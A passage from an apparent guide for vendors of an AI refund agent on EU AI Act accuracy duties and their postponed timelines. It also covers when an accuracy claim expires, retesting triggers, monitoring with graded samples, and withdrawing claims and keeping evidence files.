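For some products, European law will soon require a statement about accuracy. The EU's AI Act calls certain uses of AI high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the text on what providers of these systems must put in the instructions for use, which go to the organizations that use the system. They include:

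- the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and how the provider measured it
- known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level
- performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate
- information about the test data, where appropriate
- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance
- the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs, including software updates

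The European Commission's *Article 15* page states that a system must perform consistently throughout its life. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum percentage.

These duties go further than RefundBot's claim by requiring a provider to state the accuracy users can *expect*, so a past test result is not enough.

A refund agent is probably not high-risk. But the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's "intended purpose" to include what the provider states in promotional and sales materials. If the vendor advertised that RefundBot could also rank job applicants, the ad could help bring the product under the high-risk rules.

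The duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them just before that date.

A system already on the market by then is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without an accuracy declaration as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Most AI products change so often that this exemption probably won't last long, but it gives companies a reason to describe a large change as a small one.

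There is also no official method for measuring accuracy. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until these are ready, two providers could both declare "92%" and mean different things.

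### Why a claim expires

"RefundBot 3.2 resolved 92% of refund requests in our test" will always be true. But it will become misleading if the vendor still shows it in 2028, when it sells version 5, because buyers will assume that version 5 does about as well.

The figure can become out of date in three ways. The vendor may update the agent. The company that supplies the underlying model may alter it, possibly without telling the vendor. Or the vendor's customers may change. If the share of non-English requests rises from 15% to 30%, for example, expected accuracy falls from 92% to about 90%.

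The vendor should decide in advance which events require a new test:

| Event | Test | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model, or a rebuilt agent | New random sample | The vendor doesn't use it for the new version |
| Small change to instructions or tools | Old and new versions on the same 500 requests | It stays if accuracy holds, with a note on what changed |
| Answers to a fixed set of requests shift, though the vendor changed nothing | The same comparison, using saved results | The vendor suspends it if accuracy has dropped |
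| Different mix of requests | Recalculated average | The vendor changes the figure |
| New type of store, language or fraud | New sample of those requests | The vendor narrows it until the test is done |
| Twelve months without any of these | New random sample | It expires |

The twelve months are a rough choice, and a product whose users or suppliers change quickly needs a shorter period.

For small changes, the vendor can use the same method as for comparing rivals. Suppose only the old version is right on 22 of the 500 requests and only the new version on 10, so the new version scores 2.4 percentage points lower. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time, so the vendor should test more requests before it keeps the claim.

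Changes that a supplier makes are harder to notice. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires the provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The refund vendor could ask for similar terms, such as 30 days' notice of any change and the right to stay on a fixed version for a year. A small vendor may lack the bargaining power to get them, and would then have to rely on re-running its fixed set of requests, perhaps every week.

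### Monitoring the agent in use

A vendor that waits for one of these events may miss a gradual decline. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 72*. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist for providers, includes an alert when performance drops.

The refund vendor could set up such an alert by having people grade a random sample of live decisions each month. The sample size determines how soon it would notice a problem. Suppose accuracy falls from 92.2% to 88%:

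| Decisions graded per month | Errors that set off the alert | Chance of a false alert in a month | Chance of catching the drop in its first month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 | about 2% | 53% | $1,300 |
| 500 | 52 | about 2% | 88% | $3,300 |

The costs assume the same grading time and pay as before. With either sample, the vendor has roughly a one in four chance of at least one false alert in a year, so after an alert it should grade more decisions before withdrawing anything.

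Complaints, repeat messages from customers and the share of requests that go to employees are easier to track. They can give an early warning but can't replace the graded sample. Customers who wrongly receive money rarely complain, so an agent that started giving out too much money could score better on these measures.

### Withdrawing the claim and keeping the file

If the larger sample confirms that accuracy is now 88%, the vendor should promptly remove the 92% claim, even if its engineers expect to fix the problem within weeks. Under the FTC's rules, the vendor needs adequate support for as long as it keeps making the claim. It can publish a new figure once it has tested the repaired version.

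A vendor can usually take a number off its website easily, but the same figure may also be in sales presentations, contract bids, app store listings and resellers' brochures. The vendor should keep a list of every place it has used the claim, and tell resellers to stop using it. It should also tell existing customers that the claim has been withdrawn, because they may have cut staff expecting 92%.

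All of this is much easier if the vendor keeps one evidence file for each claim. The records that the FTC required from IntelliVision are a good start for the test itself. The file should also contain:

- the exact wording, each place it appears and the date it first appeared there
- the test plan and pass mark, with proof that they came before the results
- the number of versions the vendor tried before it chose this one
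- for comparisons, the rival's version and the source of every score
- the monthly monitoring results, including false alerts
- the date on which the claim expires

The file should also name the person who approved the claim and someone who can order its removal. The second person should preferably work outside sales, because a salesperson on commission would lose money by withdrawing a figure that helps sell the product.
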